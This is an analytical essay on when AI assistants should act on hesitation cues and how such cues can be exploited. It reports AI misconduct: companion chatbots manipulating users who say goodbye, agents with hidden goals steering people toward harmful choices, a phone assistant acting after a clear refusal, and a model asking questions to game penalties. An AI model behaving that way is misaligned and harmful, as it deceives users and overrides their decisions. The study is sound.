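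In a study of 32 people answering factual questions, well-timed help raised accuracy from 41% to 62%. The share of cases in which the system missed someone who needed help fell from 50.9% to 22.9%. Because the comparison conditions gave help at random moments or adjusted the timing in the wrong direction, the experiment is good evidence that timing matters, but it doesn't show how the system would compare with a well-designed help button. The system also used a sensor on the user's skin, which chat assistants don't usually have. And the questions had correct answers, whereas the choice between two insurance plans depends partly on what the user wants.

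People also differ in when they want help. Candon and colleagues had 194 people play a video game twice with a computer-controlled partner. The partner came to the player's side of the screen early in one game and only after finishing its own work in the other. Adding players' recorded reactions to their survey answers improved predictions of which behavior they preferred.

A simpler way for an assistant to learn someone's preferred timing is to let them correct its timing. In He, Liang and Liang (2026), *Tap-to-Adapt*, 20 people talked to a voice assistant for 80 minutes and tapped the screen to make it answer or stop. The assistant learned from each tap, and people needed to tap less and less. But they had also adapted to the assistant by changing how fast they spoke and how long they paused, so some of the improvement came from the users. A pause can therefore change meaning once people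 know how the assistant responds to it.

### When a question is worth its cost

A question is worth asking only if some answer to it would change what the assistant does. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* puts this as a formula:

Value of a question = expected result of the best choice after hearing the answer − expected result of the best choice now

Suppose the insurance user's medical bills next year will be either $1,000 or $6,000, and the assistant considers the two equally likely. Including the monthly payments, plan A would cost $4,720 with the lower bills and $9,720 with the higher ones, an average of $7,220. Plan B would cost $6,400 or $6,900, an average of $6,650, so the assistant should recommend B if it doesn't ask. If it asks and the user knows the answer, it can recommend A for the lower bills and B for the higher ones, which reduces the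 average to $5,810. Asking would therefore save an average of $840, easily enough to justify a few seconds of the user's time. Asking the user's age would save nothing if the answer didn't affect the price or the expected bills.

People follow this logic to some extent. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people scenarios such as a bartender answering a customer who asks what drinks there are. Participants were more likely to ask what the customer wanted when the customer's tastes were unclear and the list was long. When the list was short, they tended to name everything on it. In a second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they were to give various responses to a request, such as a friend asking for a pot from "the cabinet". With two closed cabinets instead of one, the rating for asking which cabinet rose by about 20 points out of 100, and a third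 cabinet made no further difference. Making the possible mistake more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, raised the rating by only about 4.5 points. The situations were imagined, but the results suggest that a model trained to ask only as often as people do may not be cautious enough when a mistake would be serious.

Language models ask even less often than people do. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) cites research in which models tended to pick one interpretation of an ambiguous question and answer that. Training can change this, but a model may learn to ask for the wrong reasons. Cursor's Composer, for example, asked questions to avoid penalties.

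In *Learning to Clarify*, researchers removed some of the details from descriptions of photographs and trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to recover them by questioning a simulated user. The reward was the share of missing details that appeared in the model's final description. With one question allowed for each missing detail, the trained model recovered 78% of them, compared with 28% for the original model. Both recovered about 14% when they couldn't ask questions, so the training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses.

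The researchers then tested both models with 76 people, who each tried to recreate six photographs by describing them and answering questions for as long as they liked. People answered an average of 2.81 questions from the trained model and 4.90 from the original, and the trained model's final images were closer to the photographs. But its questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers to them were about 17 words longer. Whole exchanges with the trained model averaged 267 words, compared with 195 for the original, although each round took about a minute and a half less. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) makes the related point that the number of questions is a poor measure of the burden on the user.

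This experiment tested which questions to ask, but not when to stop, because both models kept asking until the person wanted to stop. In simulations where the trained models could decide when to stop, they stopped too early, and the share of missing details they recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower. Participants could also look at the target photograph throughout. The insurance user has nothing similar to consult when choosing a plan, and might not know the answer to a good question.

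Models that have learned to ask can still go wrong. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes models that wrote a question and then made up the user's answer, or that just restated the request. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants that operate a phone, includes a case in which the assistant asked for permission, was clearly refused, and then blocked the sender of a message anyway. The calculation assigns asking a low penalty only because it assumes that the assistant will do nothing if the user says no.

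A model can sometimes avoid asking by covering more than one interpretation, as the bartenders did with a short list. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to choose between guessing, answering several interpretations and asking. They told the model the penalty for each question and each word, and it adjusted its choices even to penalties it hadn't encountered in training. A voice assistant could have a higher penalty per word than a text assistant, since listening to two answers is slow.

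### Acting on a weak inference

Most inferences from hesitation will be too weak to act on, but besides asking an open question, an assistant could offer something the user can easily ignore, such as a small button for comparing the plans in a bad year. Suppose that showing the button has a downside of only 0.5 for the user, but that half of the people who want help never notice it. Its expected value is 5p − 0.5. With the earlier figures, it is better than silence when p is above 0.1 and better than an open question when p is below 0.3. A button therefore suits the weakest cues, such as a single pause. JetBrains' notifications worked in a similar way, though the 62% dismissal rate after rejected edits shows that even a small notification can be a nuisance.

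The assistant could also state its guess so that the user can correct it. For the insurance user, it might say that it assumes they care most about avoiding a large bill and therefore recommends plan B. This adds only one sentence to read and doesn't delay the answer. However, people may follow a confident wrong guess and appear to confirm it, a problem that Lumière's experts ran into. The conditional wording those experts adopted is safer. The assistant can say that it recommends plan B if the user expects more than about $3,180 in medical bills and plan A if they expect less, which also tells the user what would change the recommendation.

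Before an irreversible step, the assistant should slow down even if it is fairly sure what the user wants. It could fill in the enrollment form, show the plan, the monthly price and the deductible, and wait for the user to submit the form. LookOut similarly drafted appointments and left the user to edit and save them. A cancellation period also helps, because it makes a serious mistake easier to undo. But slowing down when a deadline is close could make the user miss it, so the assistant should mention the deadline and leave the decision with the user.

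In the insurance conversation, the user has asked directly which plan the assistant would pick, so staying silent or only asking a question would be a poor response. The assistant could give the conditional recommendation, then ask whether the user expects surgery or regular treatment next year and whether they need a particular doctor or drug covered. It could write this from the two messages alone. The formula for the value of a question also applies to cues. The 40-second pause is useful only if it would change the reply, and here it probably wouldn't. The deleted fragment might have led the assistant to mention coverage, but the question about doctors and drugs lets the user raise it.

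## Evidence that hesitation can be exploited

The cues that help an assistant decide when to offer help could also help a seller decide how hard to push. The clearest evidence comes from bargaining experiments, because the experimenter knows exactly how much the goods are worth to each buyer and can check what the buyer's timing reveals about that value.

### Slow refusals in a bargaining game

In *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2023) had pairs of people bargain over a voucher. It was worth nothing to the seller and between 0 and 100 points to the buyer, and only the buyer knew the amount. The seller named a price and, if the buyer refused, could name one more, but gains from a second-round deal shrank by 20%. So buyers sometimes refused a profitable price in the hope of a better one.

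Suppose a seller asks 40 points for a voucher and two buyers refuse, one who values it at 50 and one who values it at 60. Refusing is harder for the second buyer, who gives up a gain of 20 points instead of 10, so they tend to take longer. A seller who knows only that both refused might offer each of them a second price of 25. A seller who also knows how long each buyer took might offer 20 to the quick one and 30 to the slow one. At a price of 30, the slow buyer earns 0.8 × (60 − 30) = 24 points, which is 8 fewer than the 0.8 × (60 − 20) = 32 they would have earned if they had refused quickly and been offered 20.

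In every version of the experiment, buyers refused more slowly when the offer was better for them. Whether sellers used this information depended on how noticeable it was. In one experiment, 66 people took the seller's role and made second offers to buyers who had already refused a price. These sellers could see how many seconds each buyer had taken to refuse, but nobody told them what the number meant. Of the 66, 57 tended to ask slower buyers for a higher price.

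In the other experiment, which had 90 participants, sellers got a message as soon as the buyer had decided. Sellers who got it from the start made little use of it. Others played 20 rounds without it, then read a new line in the instructions explaining that they would now get it, and these sellers charged slower buyers more. Konovalov and Krajbich conclude that people know what a slow refusal means but don't always think to pay attention to it. When they surveyed 179 people who bargain, 44% said they paid attention to how long the other side took to respond.

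After a refusal, sellers who could see how long the buyer took to respond earned an average of 14.1 points, compared with 11.6 for sellers who couldn't. In the second half of the live experiment, the corresponding figures were 13.7 and 10.7. Buyers earned an average of 18.4 points when sellers could see their timing and 21.1 when they couldn't, although that difference could be due to chance. One other comparison showed no gain for sellers.

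In the second half of the live experiment, some buyers tried to protect themselves by answering faster when they knew the seller could see their timing. In a separate task, people chose between two past refusals, knowing they would get whatever second offer had followed the one they picked. They tended to pick the faster refusal. But buyers who sped up still took longer to refuse good offers than bad ones, so a seller could still learn something from their timing. People who rush are also more likely to accept a bad offer or refuse a good one.

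Revealing hesitation can help some buyers and hurt others. Konovalov and Krajbich calculate what would happen in theory if buyers always refused quickly when the price was above their value and always hesitated when it was below, without trying to hide it. The seller would open at 62.5 points instead of 45, then drop to 31.25 instead of 37.5 after a quick refusal. The seller's expected profit would rise from 22.5 points to 31.25. By the same figures, buyers' average gain would fall from about 16 points to 11. Only buyers who value the voucher at more than 62.5 points would lose, while those who value it at between 31.25 and 62.5 would get a better deal.

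### Slow replies on eBay

Buyers in the laboratory had 11 seconds to decide and nothing else to do, whereas an eBay seller may take days to answer a buyer who offers less than the listed price. Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich (2025), in *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*, analyzed existing records of eBay bargaining and offers from their own experiment. In both data sets, people took hours longer to accept bad offers and to reject good ones.

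A summary of the project *Response time in negotiation on eBay* gives the example of a buyer who offers $15 for a $22 poster. One seller refuses quickly, and another seller of a similar poster refuses after a long delay. The slow seller probably came closer to accepting, so the buyer should try again with that seller.

Buyers on eBay did the opposite, and were less likely to make another offer to a slow seller, perhaps because they took the delay as a lack of interest. Delays also revealed less about refusals, since the link between offer quality and response time was only half as strong for refusals as for acceptances. So the eBay study shows that timing carries usable information in a real market, but not that people there exploit it.

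The pattern in the study appeared across millions of exchanges, even though eBay sellers sleep, work and forget to check their messages. This is some evidence against the objection that delays from reading, typing and interruptions would hide any signal in everyday conversation. One slow reply is still weak evidence about one person, but a company that talks to millions of people can profit from a slightly informative cue because it only needs to be right on average.

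In the invented example from the section on decision time, 200 of 1,000 users were undecided, and so were 120 of the 320 who paused for a long time. Suppose that a sales pitch earns the company an average of $5 from each undecided user and loses it $1 from everyone else, because it annoys them:

Pitching to everyone = 200 × $5 − 800 × $1 = $200

Pitching only to those who paused = 120 × $5 − 200 × $1 = $400

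Even such a weak cue doubles the company's profit. A helpful assistant would ask before acting on it, but the company has much less reason to ask, because the user bears most of the harm from a bad guess.

### When users say goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps are chatbots that people use for friendship, support or romance. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied how these apps respond when users say they are leaving. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), between 11% and 20% of users said goodbye before they left, depending on the dataset, and on some apps more than half did so after long conversations.

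A goodbye is a much clearer cue than a pause, and it doesn't mean the user is undecided. But a reply at that point could still change what the user does. An app that earns money from engagement also has a motive to interfere then, as De Freitas told the Gazette.

The researchers first audited six popular apps. They ran 200 conversations on each app, in which a language model played the user for four exchanges, then sent a prewritten goodbye and recorded the reply. Two people classified the replies. On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed that the chatbot would suffer, demanded an answer to a question, hinted at something the user would miss, or role-played grabbing the user by the arm. None of the replies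 from the sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, used these tactics.

More recent accounts give slightly different figures for the same result. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary of a talk by De Freitas, puts the share at over one-third, and Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, puts it at nearly 40%. Both are consistent with the 37.4% figure, which excludes Flourish; the share across all six apps is 31%.

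The audit shows what the apps did, but not why. A company might have told its chatbot to discourage people from leaving, or the chatbot might have learned to do so from training on users' reactions. It might also have been imitating clingy characters in fiction. Because the users were simulated, the audit also can't show how real people would have responded.

To find that out, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Participants received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table gives the averages after the goodbye:

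| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Claims that the chatbot needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |

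All five replies kept people in the conversation longer, and the hint about "one more thing" worked best. The researchers report that manipulative replies raised engagement by up to 14 times. That figure must refer to the number of messages, since time rose about sixfold at most and words sevenfold, although the averages in the table give a rise in messages of nearly 16 times. The multiple is large mainly because people who got a neutral reply wrote almost nothing. The most effective reply added a little over 80 seconds and between three and four messages.

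Many of the extra messages were further attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. About 43% of participants answered politely, some even after the chatbot had "grabbed" them.

Curiosity was the main reason people stayed after the "one more thing" reply. Anger also played a part with all five replies. Angry participants sent more messages and wrote more words, often to object, but anger didn't explain the extra time. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the curiosity hook worked about as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one, so it didn't depend on a long relationship with the chatbot.

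A third experiment tested whether such tactics would backfire on the company. The researchers showed 1,137 people a short exchange that ended with one of the replies and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 for people who saw the neutral reply, 74 for those who saw the chatbot grab the user, and 70 for those who saw it claim to need them. The curiosity hook, which had kept people longest, was among the tactics least likely to drive them away, with an average of 43, about the same as the neutral reply.

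Participants rated the hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply when they saw it written down. De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting this tactic when an app uses it on them. According to Harvard VPAL's summary, people who suspected manipulation were less likely to stay in the conversation out of curiosity, which suggests that warning users about the tactic might help.

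These results come from companion apps and paid participants, but a general assistant could use the same tactic. If the insurance user wrote that they would think about it and come back tomorrow, the assistant could reply that one clause in plan A catches most people out. If the clause exists, the assistant should describe it in that reply instead of using it to keep the user in the conversation.

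### AI agents with a hidden goal

The farewell experiments measured whether people stayed, but not whether they made worse choices for themselves. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to discuss decisions with one of three AI agents, all based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants made either financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial cases, the harmful options included a product that probably didn't exist and one with a low initial price but high subscription fees.

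Participants rated the four options, talked to the agent for at least ten turns and rated the options again. The neutral agent had instructions to act in the user's interest. The manipulative agent had instructions to steer the user toward a particular harmful option, without revealing this. A third agent had the same hidden goal and also a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency. The table shows how often participants changed to a harmful option or to the good one:

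| Type of decision | Agent | Changed to a harmful option | Changed to the good option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Financial | Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Financial | Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Emotional | Manipulative | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Emotional | Manipulative, with tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The abstract gives different figures for two of the financial results (35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the manipulative one). Sabour and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, but with either pair of figures, the share of decisions that shifted to a harmful option was at least 26 percentage points higher with the manipulative agent.

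The list of tactics made no difference to how often people changed to a harmful option, but it made them more suspicious. In the financial cases, 29% of participants who talked to the agent with tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13% for the other manipulative agent and none for the neutral one. Most people still found both manipulative agents helpful. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to cause harm. That is a little too strong, because both manipulative agents also had instructions to consider the vulnerabilities that went with each user's personality.

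The decisions were also hypothetical. Participants read a prewritten request from an imaginary user and chose among unbranded products, so they had no money at stake and no experience with the options. People may be more careful with their own money. On the other hand, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable.

The agents knew each participant's personality scores from a short questionnaire, but they had no information about pauses, deletions or edits. The experiment shows that an assistant can change people's choices when that is its goal, but it doesn't test whether reading hesitation would make the assistant better at this. Participants rated their confidence before each conversation, but the main results don't compare how easily unsure and confident people were swayed. In those results, people with lower self-esteem were somewhat more likely to switch to a harmful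 financial option.

### Prices and offers based on behavior

Online shops already have tools that can respond to signs of hesitation. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered eight companies that sell pricing and marketing tools to other businesses to provide information about "surveillance pricing", the use of data about individuals to decide what prices or offers they get. FTC staff (2025) published early findings based on documents from six of the companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey.

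The documents describe tools that record where shoppers move the mouse, how far they scroll, how much of a video they watch and what they put in a cart without buying. Some can also draw inferences from periods of inactivity in the browser. Together, the companies had at least 250 clients, including grocery stores, clothing retailers and online casinos.

In one of the staff's examples, someone visits a sports betting site, lingers on the homepage and moves the cursor toward the button that closes the tab. The site then shows a pop-up with popular sporting events to persuade the person to stay and place a bet. This is similar to the companion apps' replies to a goodbye, except that the visitor hasn't written anything.

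However, this example and all the others in the staff paper are hypothetical. The staff say they couldn't describe any particular company's practice because they had to protect trade secrets. When the FTC announced the findings, then-chair Lina Khan said that retailers frequently use personal information to set prices, "down to their mouse movements on a webpage". The staff paper shows that the tools can collect such data, but it doesn't measure how often anyone uses them to set prices. Some of the companies disputed that their tools set individual prices at all. Several claimed that their products raised clients' revenue by 2 to 5%, but those products include ordinary pricing tools for whole stores, so the figure doesn't show what hesitation data are worth.

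In a shop, hesitation may lower the price, so customers who show no doubt end up paying more. The bargaining game had the reverse result because a slow refusal there comes from a buyer who nearly accepted, so the seller can ask for more. A shopper who leaves a full cart seems less willing to pay than one who buys at once, so the shop has a reason to send them a coupon. In another of the FTC's examples, a pharmacy sends discount codes to occasional customers who might stop coming, but excludes regular customers from the promotion because it expects them to buy anyway.

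The evidence had not improved much by late 2026. In August the FTC proposed a policy under which companies that secretly personalize prices could face federal charges (PBS News, *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*, 2026). The law firm Alston & Bird noted that the agency still hadn't released its full report on the 2024 inquiry. In a letter supporting a final policy, the House Oversight Committee (2026) pointed out that shoppers have trouble telling whether a price reflects supply and demand or an algorithm's estimate of the most they would pay. Outside researchers have much the same trouble, because they would have to compare the prices many people see at the same moment.

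### Advertising in chatbots

A company that sells ads in its chatbot has a motive to influence undecided users, and several companies have introduced such ads. Microsoft began putting ads in its Bing chatbot in 2023. In late 2024 the AI search company Perplexity started testing sponsored follow-up questions, which appear when a user is deciding what to ask next. Meta announced in 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalize ads on its other services. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a US test of ads in ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. It said that the ads would be labeled and appear below the answer, that they wouldn't affect the answer, and that advertisers wouldn't see the conversations.

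As the companies described them, these systems select ads based on what people write or say, not on how long they hesitate. But an advertiser may not need the pauses, because a request to compare two health insurance plans already shows that the user is shopping for insurance and hasn't decided. In the hesitancy tests described earlier, words were also the most informative signal.

A label below the answer at least lets users know which part is sponsored. If a company put the sponsor's message into the answer instead, many users might not notice. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang and colleagues had 179 people take part in an experiment with a chatbot that worked personalized product ads into its replies. Participants had trouble detecting the ads and preferred the replies that contained them. Similarly, most participants in Sabour and colleagues' study found the manipulative agents helpful.

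A commission could have a similar effect without any visible ad. If the company behind the insurance user's assistant earned more from plan B, the assistant could mention the risk of a large bill slightly more often and the extra $140 a month slightly less often. Everything it said could be true, and no single conversation would reveal the bias. If the company rewarded the model for sales during training, it wouldn't have to give the assistant the kind of hidden goal that Sabour and colleagues gave theirs.

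### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested a general assistant that detects indecision and then presses harder, and it is unclear whether anyone has. In the bargaining game, human sellers read people's hesitation and profited from it, but they could only change a price. The companion apps responded to an explicit goodbye. Sabour and colleagues' agents pressed people without information about who was hesitating, and the undecided users in Williams and colleagues' training experiments were simulated.

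Researchers could fill the gap by adapting the bargaining experiments. They could give a sales assistant the user's reply times and deleted text in only half of its conversations, keeping its instructions and commission the same throughout. If undecided users bought more, or regretted their purchases more, when the assistant had the cues, the cues would be the cause. A comparison with a neutral assistant would show how much of the harm came from the commission alone.

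The assistant might learn little from pauses that it couldn't learn from the user's words, so hiding telemetry from it would give users little protection. Or it might learn which users to leave alone, and annoy fewer people while selling just as much. A company that runs a shopping assistant could test this with an ordinary product test, since it already has the users and the timestamps, but it would have little reason to publish a result showing that pressure works best on people who hesitate.

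## Where help ends and manipulation or overreach begins

An experiment of that kind could show that reading hesitation sells more insurance, but it couldn't show which sales were manipulative, because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. It also wouldn't detect overreach, in which an assistant wrongs someone by what it infers or assumes about them, even if it means well and never tries to steer them.

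### Three replies to an undecided buyer

Suppose the insurance assistant has access to the 40-second pause and the deleted words "does the cheap one cover". It could send any of these replies:

- A neutral question. Is the user more worried about the monthly cost or about a large bill in a bad year?
- A tailored reassurance. Both plans cover the same treatments, so the user needn't worry about that and can feel comfortable with plan B. This is true, but the assistant doesn't mention the draft that prompted it.
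- A false deadline. The price of plan B goes up at midnight, the assistant writes, although it doesn't.

Most people would accept the question and condemn the false deadline. The main accounts of manipulation disagree about the reassurance and about why the false deadline is wrong.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. Persuasion openly offers reasons or incentives, and coercion leaves someone with only one acceptable option, but in both cases people know what is influencing them. Manipulation works because people don't know this. It usually exploits a weakness and is more effective when tailored to one person, but it only has to be hidden to count as manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) still uses this idea for AI, defining AI manipulation as covertly steering people toward an objective hidden from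 them.

Nobody understands every cause of their own decisions, so a "hidden" influence has to mean something narrower than one a person is unaware of. Susser and colleagues ask whether the influence undermines assumptions that people can usually rely on. Smokers who see a graphic warning on a cigarette packet assume that health officials want them to quit. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid officials to require the warnings, hoping that smokers would drink instead, the influence would be hidden.

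The neutral question passes this test because the user can tell what it is for. The false deadline fails, since nearly all deception counts as manipulation on this account. The reassurance probably fails too, because the user assumes the assistant sees only the messages they sent. A broker across a desk could give the same reassurance without hiding anything, since the client knows the broker saw them hesitate.

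Reassurance can be manipulative even when it is well meant. In one of Susser and colleagues' examples, a person plans an evening of drinking that they agree is a bad idea. Friends who know the person worries about their weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will see them. The person decides not to drink, which is the better decision by their own standards, but the friends have still manipulated them. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), a companion paper by the same three philosophers, argues that the deeper harm of manipulation is to people's autonomy, beyond any money they lose.

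The account requires someone to have intended the hiding, so it is harder to apply when nobody planned the influence. The reassurance is manipulative if developers told the assistant never to mention deleted drafts because users would find it creepy, but perhaps not if nobody thought about it. Manipulation in the strict sense also has to succeed, so the false deadline doesn't manipulate a user who ignores it. Susser and colleagues therefore focus on manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Their clearest case is a leaked Facebook document that, according to a 2017 newspaper report, described how advertisers could target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless". Facebook denied offering any such targeting. If Facebook did offer it, the practice was manipulative whether or not a particular teenager bought anything.

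### Bypassed reason, trickery and pressure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. The first group includes the view that manipulation is hidden influence.

Taken literally, bypassing reason means something like hypnosis, and none of the three replies does that. A user who believes the false deadline still reasons, but from a false premise. If the definition covers any influence other than rational argument, it includes the reassurance, which works partly by making the user feel comfortable. That definition is too broad, though, because it also includes dressing up for a job interview.

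On the trickery view, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or a misplaced focus of attention. The false deadline creates a false belief. Whether the reassurance is manipulative depends on the facts about the plans. If coverage isn't a problem, the user has good reason to feel calm, and the assistant hasn't tricked them, wherever it got its clue. If the user is about to have surgery and their surgeon accepts only plan A, the same reassurance, though true, could lead them to stop asking questions too soon. The test on the trickery view is therefore whether the user's resulting state of mind fits the facts, while the test on the hidden-influence view is whether the user could tell how the assistant produced it.

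Pressure means making it unpleasant to refuse, as nagging, guilt trips and the false deadline do. If an assistant mentions a real deadline in every reply for an hour, nothing is hidden or false, but on the pressure view this can still be manipulation. Susser and colleagues disagree, arguing that someone who gives in to open pressure either couldn't resist, which makes it coercion, or acted on a bad reason of their own. Their position conflicts with ordinary usage, since most people call guilt trips manipulative even when they notice them. The companion apps' replies to users who said goodbye often applied pressure just as openly.

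### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies systems that manipulate people without the designers intending it. It describes four features that a definition of manipulation might use, but doesn't settle on one definition.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. Any of the three replies could raise reward this way, including the question. Cursor's Composer, for example, learned to ask questions to avoid penalties. An incentive is therefore a reason to check for manipulation, but not proof of it. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior serves an objective. They say there is no agreed way to measure this.

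On one view, manipulation probably has to be covert, because people who know about an influence and agree to it have been persuaded, not manipulated. Covertness is difficult to test, though. Researchers can ask users whether they noticed the assistant steering them, but some will say yes only because they were asked.

Harm is the least reliable of the four. One definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it. By that standard, the false deadline doesn't harm a user who would have chosen plan B anyway. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but then a program that chooses math exercises to help students learn is also manipulating them.

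The table shows what each account implies if it is the whole definition:

| Account | Neutral question | Tailored reassurance | False deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if someone meant to hide what prompted it | Yes |
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No | No |
| Trickery | No | Only if the user's calm is misplaced | Yes |
| Pressure | No | No | Yes |
| Harm | Only if it leaves the user worse off | Only if it leaves the user worse off | Only if it leaves the user worse off |

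Whether manipulation requires intent matters most in practice, because an assistant trained on completed enrollments could learn to send the reassurance without anyone at the company planning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to handle such cases, from dropping the requirement of intent to denying that an algorithm can manipulate at all. The most useful here seems to be one based on the work of the philosopher Michael Klenk, who describes manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method shows them reasons to do what the influencer wants. A company can be careless in this way without meaning to mislead anyone, and such carelessness leaves evidence, such as a reward based on sales with no check on how the assistant made them.

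### When a well-meant inference oversteps

An assistant can overreach without trying to change the user's mind, by treating a guess about the user as permission, as an instruction, or as something it was entitled to know.

Suppose the assistant says it will start enrolling the user in plan B unless they object, and the user doesn't reply for two minutes. They may be reading the terms or answering the door. If the assistant then starts enrolling them, it has taken a step that was theirs to take, even if they wanted plan B. A company can't fix this by stating in its terms of service that silence means agreement. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that asking people to consent to data practices in advance is fundamentally flawed because it assumes they can understand everything relevant when they agree. Someone who accepts the terms can't foresee which silences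 the assistant will treat as agreement months later.

An assistant can also give its inferences more weight than what the user said. If a user pauses for a long time, deletes text several times, and then writes that they have decided on plan A, the assistant may be right that they still have doubts. It can mention the $6,000 deductible once before submitting the form. But if it keeps returning to plan B, it is treating its guess as better evidence of what the user wants than their words. Similarly, someone who declines an offer and then keeps the page open for a minute has still declined it. A cue can be a reason to slow down or check, but it shouldn't give the assistant permission the user withheld.

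The deleted fragment also raises a question of privacy. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argues that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit the setting it came from. Patients, for example, tell a doctor their symptoms but don't expect the doctor to tell their employer. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), she describes each flow by five parameters, which are the information's subject, sender, recipient and type, and the conditions under which it moves (the "transmission principle").

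When a user sends a question about coverage, the user is both the subject and the sender of the information, the company is the recipient, the information type is a coverage question, and the transmission principle is that the user chose to send it. If the company collects the deleted fragment, only the transmission principle changes. That is enough to make the flow suspect, even though the company receives similar questions all day.

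Inferences make the problem worse. If the deleted question had ended with the word "chemotherapy", the company could have inferred a probable illness. Nissenbaum rejects the common corporate argument that a company can use whatever it infers from data it obtained legitimately. Her best-known example is the retailer Target, which analyzed purchases to identify pregnant customers. People who accepted that the store knew what they had bought were shocked that it knew about the pregnancy. She suggests that the stricter expectations about pregnancy information may even apply to the purchase records used to infer it, such as those for vitamins and toiletries.

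Nissenbaum's theory is harder to apply to pauses. She acknowledges that what she calls data primitives, such as single mouse clicks, fall outside its norms because they have no meaning on their own. A 40-second pause is similar, and hardly anyone has expectations about who may know of it. But people are likely to have expectations about who may know that they are frightened of a diagnosis, so any limit has to cover what the company infers as well as what it records.

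Under contextual integrity, a new flow of information can be acceptable, depending on whose interests it serves, how it fits with wider ethical values, and whether it supports the purposes of the setting. Nissenbaum explains medical confidentiality partly in this way. Patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's. Users who learned that an assistant read their drafts might similarly stop asking about the illnesses that matter most to their choice of plan. But a check that ran only on the user's device and warned them before they sent a card number might well be acceptable.

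Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, argues that the theory would favor companies if courts adopted it as a legal standard. Judges would have to compare each new technology with some older setting, as scholars once compared search engines with public libraries. An insurance chat could be compared to a broker's office, a search box or a private notebook, and a company with good lawyers would argue for whichever comparison allowed the most collection. It could also argue that reading drafts helps users get better advice. Diamantis's objection is strong for pauses, which have no settled norms. It is weaker for drafts, because users already understand that pressing send is what shares their words. A specific ban on collecting unsent text would give a company less to argue about than a general duty to respect context.

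### When the preference doesn't exist yet

An assistant can respect or override a preference only if the user has one. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews evidence that people often build their preferences while answering a question, particularly when the choice is important, complex or unfamiliar. In a study Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on a Las Vegas casino floor, people considered two bets. One offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average.

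People chose the two bets about equally often. But when they named their lowest selling price for each bet, about 88% asked more for the one with the large prize. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% did so. The researchers proposed that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward too little, while people who choose pay more attention to the chances. Several economists tried to eliminate these reversals with larger stakes and clearer instructions, and mostly failed. Others succeeded in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Someone who buys health insurance once a year doesn't have those conditions.

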